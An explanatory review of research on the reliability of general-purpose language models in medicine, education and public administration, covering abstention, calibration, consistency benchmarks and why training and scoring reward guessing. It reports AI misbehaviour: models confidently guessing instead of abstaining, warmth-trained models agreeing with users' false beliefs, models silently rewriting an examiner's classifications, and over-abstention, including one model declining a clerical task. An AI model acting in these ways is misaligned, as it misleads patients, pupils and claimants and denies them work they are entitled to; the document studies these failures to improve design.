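# How general-purpose AI might be redesigned for medicine, education and public administration

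## What the proposed redesign is about

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that answer questions, write text and carry out many other tasks on request. Doctors, teachers and officials now use them for work in which a wrong answer can injure a patient or leave a family without income. Some researchers argue that developers should design the models so that people can foresee their errors or catch them in time, because higher accuracy alone will not make the models fit for this work.

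In 2024 a team from Valencia and Cambridge argued in the journal Nature for redesigning general-purpose AI, after tests in which newer models tended to give wrong answers where they might have declined to answer. In Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, team member Wout Schellaert called for "a fundamental change" in the design and development of general-purpose AI, especially for high-risk uses. He said supervision by users would not solve the problem because people rely on the models too much and miss their mistakes.

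### From base model to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In the first stage, pre-training, a program processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it only continues text, and it may well continue a question with another question.

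For years, most progress came from scaling up models, which means using more parameters, training data and computing power. According to the Report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both approaches produce abilities that the Report calls "jagged", meaning that the same system does well on very hard tests but fails at some basic tasks.

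In instruction tuning, which comes after pre-training, developers train the base model on requests paired with good responses, and often on human ratings, so that it follows requests and answers them in the way people prefer. The answers people prefer are not always true. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the automatic scorers used in this training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

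In their own experiment, they tested the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. It also widened the gap between the probability a model assigned to an answer and the share of such answers that were right by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. In the worst case, a small model from Google's Gemma family, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while the gap grew from 6 points to 42. In all three model families, the larger of the two tuned models had the smaller gap. None of the six is a leading commercial system, and multiple-choice questions are more clear-cut than the questions patients ask, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings. The experiment does show that tuning can make a model right more often while making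 its probabilities a worse guide to when it is right.

### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. For the redesign, reliability means whether people can tell when an answer will be right.

Suppose a clinic tests two models on the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 900 right. The 100 questions about children's doses are the only ones the first model gets wrong. Once the clinic knows this, it sends those questions to a pharmacist and uses the model for the rest. The pharmacist checks 100 questions, and no error gets through.

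The second model's 100 errors could be in easy questions as well as hard ones, and nothing in the wording marks them. If the pharmacist checks 100 of its answers at random, she will find about ten errors, and the other 90 or so will reach patients. To find them all, she must check all 1,000 answers, and then the model has saved her very little work. A patient who asks this model ten questions has about a 35% chance of getting ten right answers (0.9 to the power of ten).

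The two models tie when ranked by accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize current tests of AI agents (models that take actions as well as produce text) for missing such differences in reliability. They use "reliability" more broadly, to cover four things: consistency from one run to the next, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm a failure does. The clinic's problem with its second model is that its failures are hard to predict.

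An earlier paper, which came largely from the same Valencia and Cambridge institutions as the 2024 study, turns the idea into a measure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. How winding the road is suffices to forecast the first system's failures, and fog suffices for the second. Two more require both facts. For the last two, no simple formula based on bends and fog gives a useful forecast. The paper defines a system's unpredictability as the loss that remains when the best forecaster from some fixed class has done its work. One common loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of success and what happened (1 for success, 0 for failure). The clinic's first model then has an unpredictability of zero, since a forecaster who knows about the children's doses never errs. For the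 second, the best available forecast is 90% every time, with an average loss of

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09.

Under this definition, a model's reliability depends on who is forecasting. A parent who has never heard about the problem with children's doses cannot use the pattern, so for that parent the first model is no more reliable than the second. A model that is always wrong is perfectly predictable but useless, so the paper proposes a balance between success and predictability.

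It nonetheless concludes that predictability should take priority over performance, but such examples can't support so strong a claim. If the second model made one scattered error in 1,000 instead of one in 100, many clinics would sensibly choose it over the first. Predictability matters most where errors are too common to ignore and too serious to let through, and the argument for redesign depends on both conditions.

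### Declining to answer, and knowing how sure to be

A model that declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong would spare the pharmacist much of her checking. Abstention means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or the question lacks the information needed to answer it. Refusal means declining because an answer would be harmful or against policy, whether or not the model knows it. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, counts both as abstention. The distinction matters because a model that reliably declines to explain how to make a weapon may still invent a drug dose. Over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly.

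Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers instead of abstaining. The examples below are invented.

| | Clinic | Classroom | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | A nurse asks for a child's dose and leaves out the weight; the model replies that it cannot give a dose without it. | A pupil asks who founded the village school; the model replies that it does not know. | A caseworker asks whether a claimant qualifies but gives no income; the model says that the answer depends on it. |
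| Refusal | A caller asks how to obtain opioids with a false prescription; the model declines. | A pupil asks how to make an explosive; the model declines. | A caller asks how to forge a payslip; the model declines. |
| Over-abstention | The model will not say what a normal body temperature is, though it would have got it right. | The model will not explain why there are seasons, though its explanation would have been correct. | The model will not give a filing deadline that it would have stated correctly. |
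| Calibration | Of 100 diagnoses offered at 80% confidence, 80 prove right. | Of 50 solutions offered at 60% confidence, 30 are correct. | Of 200 answers on eligibility offered at 95% confidence, 190 are correct. |
| Coverage | The model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and leaves 300 to a nurse: 70%. | The model answers 45 of 50 homework questions: 90%. | The model answers 120 of 200 caseworkers' queries: 60%. |

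Real replies do not always divide clearly into answers and abstentions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tells its automatic judge to count a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know" or points out a flaw in the question. A reply that accepts a flawed question without enough of a caveat does not count. Wen and colleagues also allow for partial abstention, where the model says that it cannot answer and then guesses.

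A reliable model needs more than good calibration. If the clinic's second model attached "90% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist still wouldn't know which answers to check. She also needs confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Asking a model how sure it is can also give a biased reading. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, presented sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's, confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the question was asked.

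Coverage is of little use without selective error, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answered. In the table's clinic example, the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions. If 35 of those answers are wrong, selective error is 5%. If the same model had to answer every question and got 750 right, its accuracy over all 1,000 would rise from 66.5% to 75%, but the number of wrong answers would rise from 35 to 250. The second arrangement would rank higher on a test that reports only accuracy, but the clinic would probably want the first, provided it has a nurse free for the other 300 questions.

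The same example shows why over-abstention is hard to measure. When the model had to answer the 300 questions it had skipped, it got 85 right, so 85 of its abstentions were unnecessary. Researchers rarely have that second run. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains, and Wen and colleagues list a similar formula. If all 1,000 questions have an answer, that rate is 30%, even though the model would have answered 215 of the 300 skipped questions incorrectly. A model can therefore have a high published over-abstention rate even if it was usually right to abstain.

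### What makes the three fields high-stakes

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria for judging whether a use of AI carries high risk. They include how far people depend on the outcome, whether their knowledge, status or age puts them in a weak position, and how easily the outcome can be reversed.

Harm in these fields is often hard to undo. A patient cannot undo taking a wrong dose. An appeal may restore a benefit after some months, but it will not bring back the flat that the tenant lost in the meantime. Harm in education is usually easier to undo, since a teacher can correct a bad explanation the next morning, but a wrong grade that closes off a course of study is harder to put right. Many uses in all three fields carry little risk, such as when a teacher asks for ten quiz questions and reads them through.

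Users also often cannot judge the answer. People ask about a symptom because they do not know what it means, and a pupil who needs an explanation is unlikely to spot a mistake in it. Leading models now pass medical exams, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

In public administration, an office also owes each claimant a correct decision, because anyone who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so being right on average is not enough. The claimant cannot take the claim to a competitor. *Recital 58* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes people who apply for essential public benefits as typically dependent on them and vulnerable in relation to the authorities. A model can affect such a decision without making it. The European Commission's AI Act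 Service Desk gives the example of a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an application for care benefits. The handler grants or refuses the benefit and remains responsible, but bases the decision on the chatbot's answers.

### Five places where a change could be made

In practice, "a fundamental change" in design could be made in five places, each controlled by different people.

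1. How models are scored. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point by Kalai and colleagues: most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess can then only gain. A test could instead deduct marks for errors and state in its instructions how it will score wrong answers and abstentions, which makes it an open-rubric evaluation.

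2. How models are trained. Developers can put abstention into the training material, for example by replacing a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and training it on the result. Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can lead to over-abstention, and that researchers disagree on whether the habit carries over to subjects outside the training material.

3. What predicts their errors. The forecast can come from people, from the model's own confidence, or from an assessor, a separate predictor that learns from past results and estimates whether an answer will be right before anyone uses the model on the task. A hospital could, in principle, attach an assessor to a model that it did not build and cannot retrain.

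4. How people check them. A doctor or caseworker who reads every answer is a safeguard only if that reading catches errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, works against it. Changes here concern the working routine, such as what the screen shows and whether the user must form a judgement before seeing the model's.

5. What rules govern deployment. Regulators and public bodies can decide which uses to allow, what evidence of reliability to demand first, and who answers for a mistake.

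All five cost money or reduce convenience, and they are harder to justify if ordinary progress will remove the problem anyway. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2022 that the mismatch between what people expect models to get right and what the models actually get right might shrink with time. The Valencia and Cambridge team compared newer models with older ones and concluded that the mismatch had not shrunk.

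## Tests of whether reliability falls as models grow

Read literally, the title of the Valencia and Cambridge study, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, describes a trend. Developers have released several generations of models since the study, so the argument for redesign depends partly on whether the trend continued.

### What the 2024 study found

This account of the study is based on the university's press release and a separate document by the researchers describing examples from newer models. Neither gives error rates, so the findings below show the direction of each change but not its size.

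The team compared models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which scientists built as a fully open project. According to Universitat Politècnica de València, the results were similar for all three.

The researchers tested whether models fail where people expect them to. Accuracy was lower on tasks that people consider difficult, but the models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, including on easy tasks. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author, gives the example of a model that solves several doctorate-level mathematics problems but gets a simple addition wrong. Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks. This widened the difficulty mismatch, in which a model fails on tasks people find easy while solving tasks they find hard. An office that gives a model only its simplest questions because they seem safe may still get wrong answers.

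Newer models were also much more likely to give a wrong answer where they might have abstained. They did not abstain more as questions got harder, as people tend to. As in the clinic example, a model that stops abstaining can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers.

The wording of a request also mattered, even with newer models. Cèsar Ferri, another author, warns that a phrasing that works well on complex tasks can produce wrong answers on simple ones. Users therefore can't rely on one phrasing for every task.

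In the last part of the study, participants could tell which tasks were hard, yet they often accepted wrong answers to those tasks as correct. The result is more worrying because they were free to say "I'm not sure", so their mistakes suggest misplaced confidence rather than forced guessing. A pharmacist who must sign for a prescription might be less trusting than a study participant, but the result still counts against the easiest defence of unreliable models, which is that a person will check the output.

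In their separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues describe similar failures in four models the study had not covered: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but failed on "myyum", answering "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest tasks, the two o1 models computed for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of saying that they could not solve the problem.

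The paper calls these examples anecdotal, and they were chosen to illustrate failures, so they show that the problems still existed in late 2024 but not how common they were. The study itself is limited as evidence about scale because a company may change a model's size, training data and tuning all at once between releases. A comparison of released models can therefore show that products are getting worse in some respect without showing that size is the cause.

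### Wrong answers where a model could abstain

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has since built a test that bears directly on the finding about abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its original form, which has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics, in fields that include health and law. The model has no search engine or other tools. It is told to say so if it does not know the answer, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't include the number of marks deducted for a wrong answer, so the test is not quite an open-rubric evaluation.

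Another model sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). The main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The AA-Omniscience Index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it abstains every time. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

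Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% in April 2026. For every 100 questions, it got 57 right, answered 37 wrongly (86% of the remaining 43), and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other six.

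Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides 86% by 57% and incorrectly concludes that the model gave 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The two percentages have different denominators, so dividing them doesn't give that ratio. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

The same arithmetic turns other published scores into counts per 100 questions. The last column is selective error, excluding partly correct answers. All figures are rounded, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from its accuracy and main score.

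| Model | Test date or version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | "Hallucination rate" | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Version 1.1, October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
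| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Version 1.1, October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

More than half the answers from each of Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 were wrong, so a user given an answer by either model faced about the same risk of error. Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate and abstained much more often, but its knowledge of the material was so limited that most of the answers it did give were wrong.

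On this test, the number of wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but the hallucination rate rose. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong, but it abstained on hardly any of the rest. The 2024 finding holds for OpenAI's models up to that point only in the sense that they usually gave an answer even when they could not answer correctly.

The latest scores show that a leading model need not behave this way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, but it gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Carbon per 100 questions. Carbon would therefore suit the clinic described earlier, which had a nurse free to handle unanswered questions.

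Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its main score is not among the top three, so it can be no higher than 46. At a 4% hallucination rate, that means Argon answers at most about half the questions.

OpenAI's models seem to have changed as well. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with a score of 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which still used the 6,000 questions. Astra was not among the three most accurate entries, so its accuracy was at most about 65%. Given its score, its hallucination rate was therefore at most roughly 60%, well below GPT-5.5's 86%.

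The hallucination rate is an inadequate measure on its own, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In the same September ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the older version, and scores from the two should be compared with care. The questions in both versions are hard by design, and a model that is wrong on 22% of them will be wrong far less often on basic facts such as normal body temperature. The test covers neither long conversations nor advice on individual cases. It can show whether a model tends to guess when it lacks an answer, but a hospital or benefits office would need its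 own questions to find out how often the model guesses.

### Whether a model does the same thing twice

A model that abstains sensibly may still give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group whose four-part definition of reliability appeared earlier, ran the broadest test of this. In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, they ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks.

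GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks made the models look better calibrated, since an agent that confidently solves a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

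Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data. They turned the results into twelve measures:

- four of consistency, covering success or failure, the kinds of action taken, the order of actions, and the use of resources;
- three of robustness, to faults, to changes in the environment and to rewording;
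- three of predictability: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score;
- two of safety, covering how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results when it does.

Their formula for consistency of success gives each task a score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, because p = 1 and p = 0 both give 1. The two agents have the same accuracy, but a benefits office could work around the second agent's consistent failures, as the clinic did with children's doses. With the first agent, a claimant who was wrongly turned down might succeed by sending in the same form again.

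A model can score lower on consistency under this formula after gaining an ability, because an agent that never solves a task scores 1 on it and one that solves it half the time scores 0. Using only five runs also inflates the score on average, because a short series of runs often comes out more uniform than the agent really is. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on every task would average about 0.49 (0.36 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 5) instead of 0.36.

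Even so, outcome consistency was low across all the models. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers scored safety separately so that good average behaviour would not hide a rare disaster. On safety, the most recent leading models broke rules markedly less often.

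Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which would help the clinic's pharmacist decide which answers to check, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

The results only partly matched the 2024 title. Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but consistency often worsened. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. The formula's side effect may also explain part of the difference, if larger models sometimes solve tasks that smaller ones never solve.

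In the Princeton results, reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, and one component of reliability often gets worse as models grow. These results do not show a general decline in reliability. They also come from two benchmarks, each run with a single software setup, and they weight the components equally, which other researchers might not do.

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never errs, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for narrow jobs, where some models may already be close to perfect. A study from Guangzhou Medical University suggests a way to check whether they are.

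In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a clerical task from medical education. The models had to extract eight details about each of 60 exam questions, such as its type, score, chapter and difficulty, and put them in a table. Each model did the whole task three times through its ordinary web interface. A question counted as a success only if all eight details were right, and a run that produced nothing scored zero.

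Five models succeeded on more than 90% of the questions, and the other seven on fewer than 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in any run. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were perfect in two runs and delivered nothing in the third. A teacher who tried either of them once would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing a flawless table. Gemini 3.5 Flash was perfect once and declined the task twice.

Some of the failures came from outside the models. The service that runs Kimi cut it off when it reached a limit on tool use, which better instructions would not have removed. It makes little difference to the teacher which part of the system failed.

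Other errors in the study were harder to notice than a missing table. On one question, four models replaced the examiner's classification of its cognitive level with their own without indicating the change. GPT-5.5, which had led Artificial Analysis' general ranking in April, finished all three runs but got every detail right on only 25.6% of the questions, mainly because it shortened or rewrote the description of what each question tested. This is an example of the difficulty mismatch in practical work, since a model that does very well on hard benchmarks did badly at filling in a table. The researchers used free or standard accounts with default settings, so another setup might have done better. Three runs on one exam are too few to establish exact rates, but they are enough to show that one successful trial is poor evidence for buying a tool.

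### What happens when the wording changes

In the Princeton study, agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. The newest models generally did somewhat better.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested how 46 models handled small changes to a request. They started from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. For each prompt they produced ten variants. Some rephrased the request, some added a compatible requirement, and some changed a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passed only if it met the requirements in all ten.

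GPT-5 met the requirements in 95.9% of the original prompts. On the stricter test, its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms, to about 78%, the best result of any model. The score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell by 54.7%, and the score for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, fell by 61.8%, the largest drop.

These drops overstate how much the wording matters. A model's score will fall when it has to pass all ten versions of a request, even if the phrasing has no effect. If GPT-5 had an independent 4.1% chance of failing each version, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases (0.959 to the power of ten). It passed all ten more often than that, which suggests that its failures cluster around certain requests and so are easier to foresee.

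Some of the sensitivity is real, though. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures. A model's rank on the original benchmark also did not perfectly predict its consistency. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th for ordinary accuracy but seventh on the stricter test.

The 2024 paper was right that users still had to think about their phrasing despite progress in the models, and this remained true of GPT-5. But the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 suggests that models have improved over time. However, IFEval checks format and length, which are much more clear-cut than how a model responds to a patient who describes the same pain in two different ways.

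### Size, or the training that comes with it

Open-weight models allow a more direct test of size, because their developers publish the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy among these models rose clearly with size, but the hallucination rate did not fall consistently. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better main scores than models of similar or larger size. Increasing a model's size seems to expand its knowledge without necessarily improving its ability to detect gaps in that knowledge.

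Large commercial models fit the same pattern. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%. Artificial Analysis suggested that the high accuracy might be due to the model's size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, xAI's later Grok 4.20 had a hallucination rate of 22%, a record low at the time, but scored well below the leading models on general ability.

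A test of conversations gives a more favourable picture of larger models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the test, HalluHard, which Swiss and German researchers built from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each opening question has two follow-ups. The researchers check whether the sources a model cites exist and support its claims.

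In the GPT-5 family, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for the smallest version, GPT-5-nano, to 71.8% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's Claude range, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. These rates are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis, which have a different basis. The companies do not train the members of a family identically, so size may not explain the whole difference. Still, the larger models hallucinated less, which is the opposite of what "declines with scale" would predict and agrees with what Sanz-Guerrero's team found for calibration.

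The other half of the 2024 title concerns models that are "more instructable", and on this point an experiment gives stronger evidence than a comparison of products. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations with people, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

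The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its results. The gap widened to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Worried patients are likely to write messages of both kinds.

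The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, depending on the test, so the retraining itself did not cause the problem. Scores on two standard benchmarks of broad knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. A developer who checked only those benchmarks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

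The experiment shows that training a chatbot to have a manner people like, in this case warmth, can cause errors. The effect appeared in all five models, large and small. Warmth is only one of the things developers train into a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that instruction tuning in general makes models less truthful.

Reliability does not generally fall as models grow. Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, and within the GPT-5 and Claude families they hallucinate less. In the Princeton tests of 15 models, the larger ones were also generally better calibrated and more robust. The main exception was consistency between runs, which was often worse in the larger models.

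Some leading models still often give wrong answers instead of abstaining, but others do not. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 answered most of the questions they could not get right, while Grok 4.20 and Gemini 4 Carbon usually abstained. Such large differences between advanced models suggest that this behavior comes from how developers train them, in which case developers can change it.

GPT-5.5's trouble with the exam table shows that the difficulty mismatch still occurs. But none of these later tests included human ratings of task difficulty, so they cannot show whether the mismatch has grown or shrunk since 2024.

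## Theory of when a model should decline to answer

Models that lack an answer may guess because their developers unintentionally rewarded guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with a mathematical argument. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech. They define hallucinations as plausible false statements and ask why models produce them and why later training does not remove them. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in 2026, and its supplement proves the same bound on errors about rare facts as the 2025 paper.

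### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Mistakes in the training text explain some false answers, but a base model would produce others even if every sentence in the text were true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with sorting finished statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do the sorting, though not always well, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and those above some cut-off can be counted as valid. They prove that a model that sorts badly in this way must also write many false statements.

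The sorting test takes half its statements from the training text, which the proof assumes to be true, and half at random from the plausible errors. In its simplest form the bound is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ.

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of plausible errors. When the model answers questions, these become the largest number of valid responses to any one question and the smallest number of errors.
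- δ concerns the statements whose probability is above the cut-off, which is 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often such statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. An error that the model wrongly accepts makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only half of 1/|E| of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in err as in the test. The model rarely produces the true statements it wrongly rejects. If δ is small, the model puts about as much probability on statements below the cut-off as the training text does. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid statements, and the rest falls on errors.

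Suppose a model has learned nothing about people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each question then has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error and gets the half of the test examples that are true wrong. With err_iiv at 0.5 and δ at 0, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. This is close to the actual error rate of 364/365, or 99.7%.

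δ measures a weak form of calibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions of the training text, so training pushes it in that direction. The errors are therefore a by-product of doing pretraining well. A model can avoid them only by departing from the training text, for example by saying "I don't know" much more often than the text does.

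Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, not in general, as some researchers have concluded. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor assistant, but it would never hallucinate.

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of a base model's error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many never appear, a method of estimation that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a biologist who has caught many species only once can expect to keep catching new ones. The birthdays that appear once are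 not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may have memorized them.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The third term is large unless N is very large. With sr at 20% and δ at 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The bound also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. A clinic for rare diseases gets more questions about obscure facts than that, so it should expect more errors.

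Better models remove other kinds of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, counts letters reliably. But a model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. It may find the date with a search engine, but if the search fails, it still has to guess or abstain.

### Why errors survive later training

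After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain on the questions it would get wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however low p is. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

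They examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common such scoring is. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The others were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention may score below a hallucination. The sample is small and dates from mid-2025, but OpenAI and Google cited these tests when presenting their models.

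OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows what such scoring can hide by comparing two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table can be derived from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective error | 54% | 76% |

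The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting as little as 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

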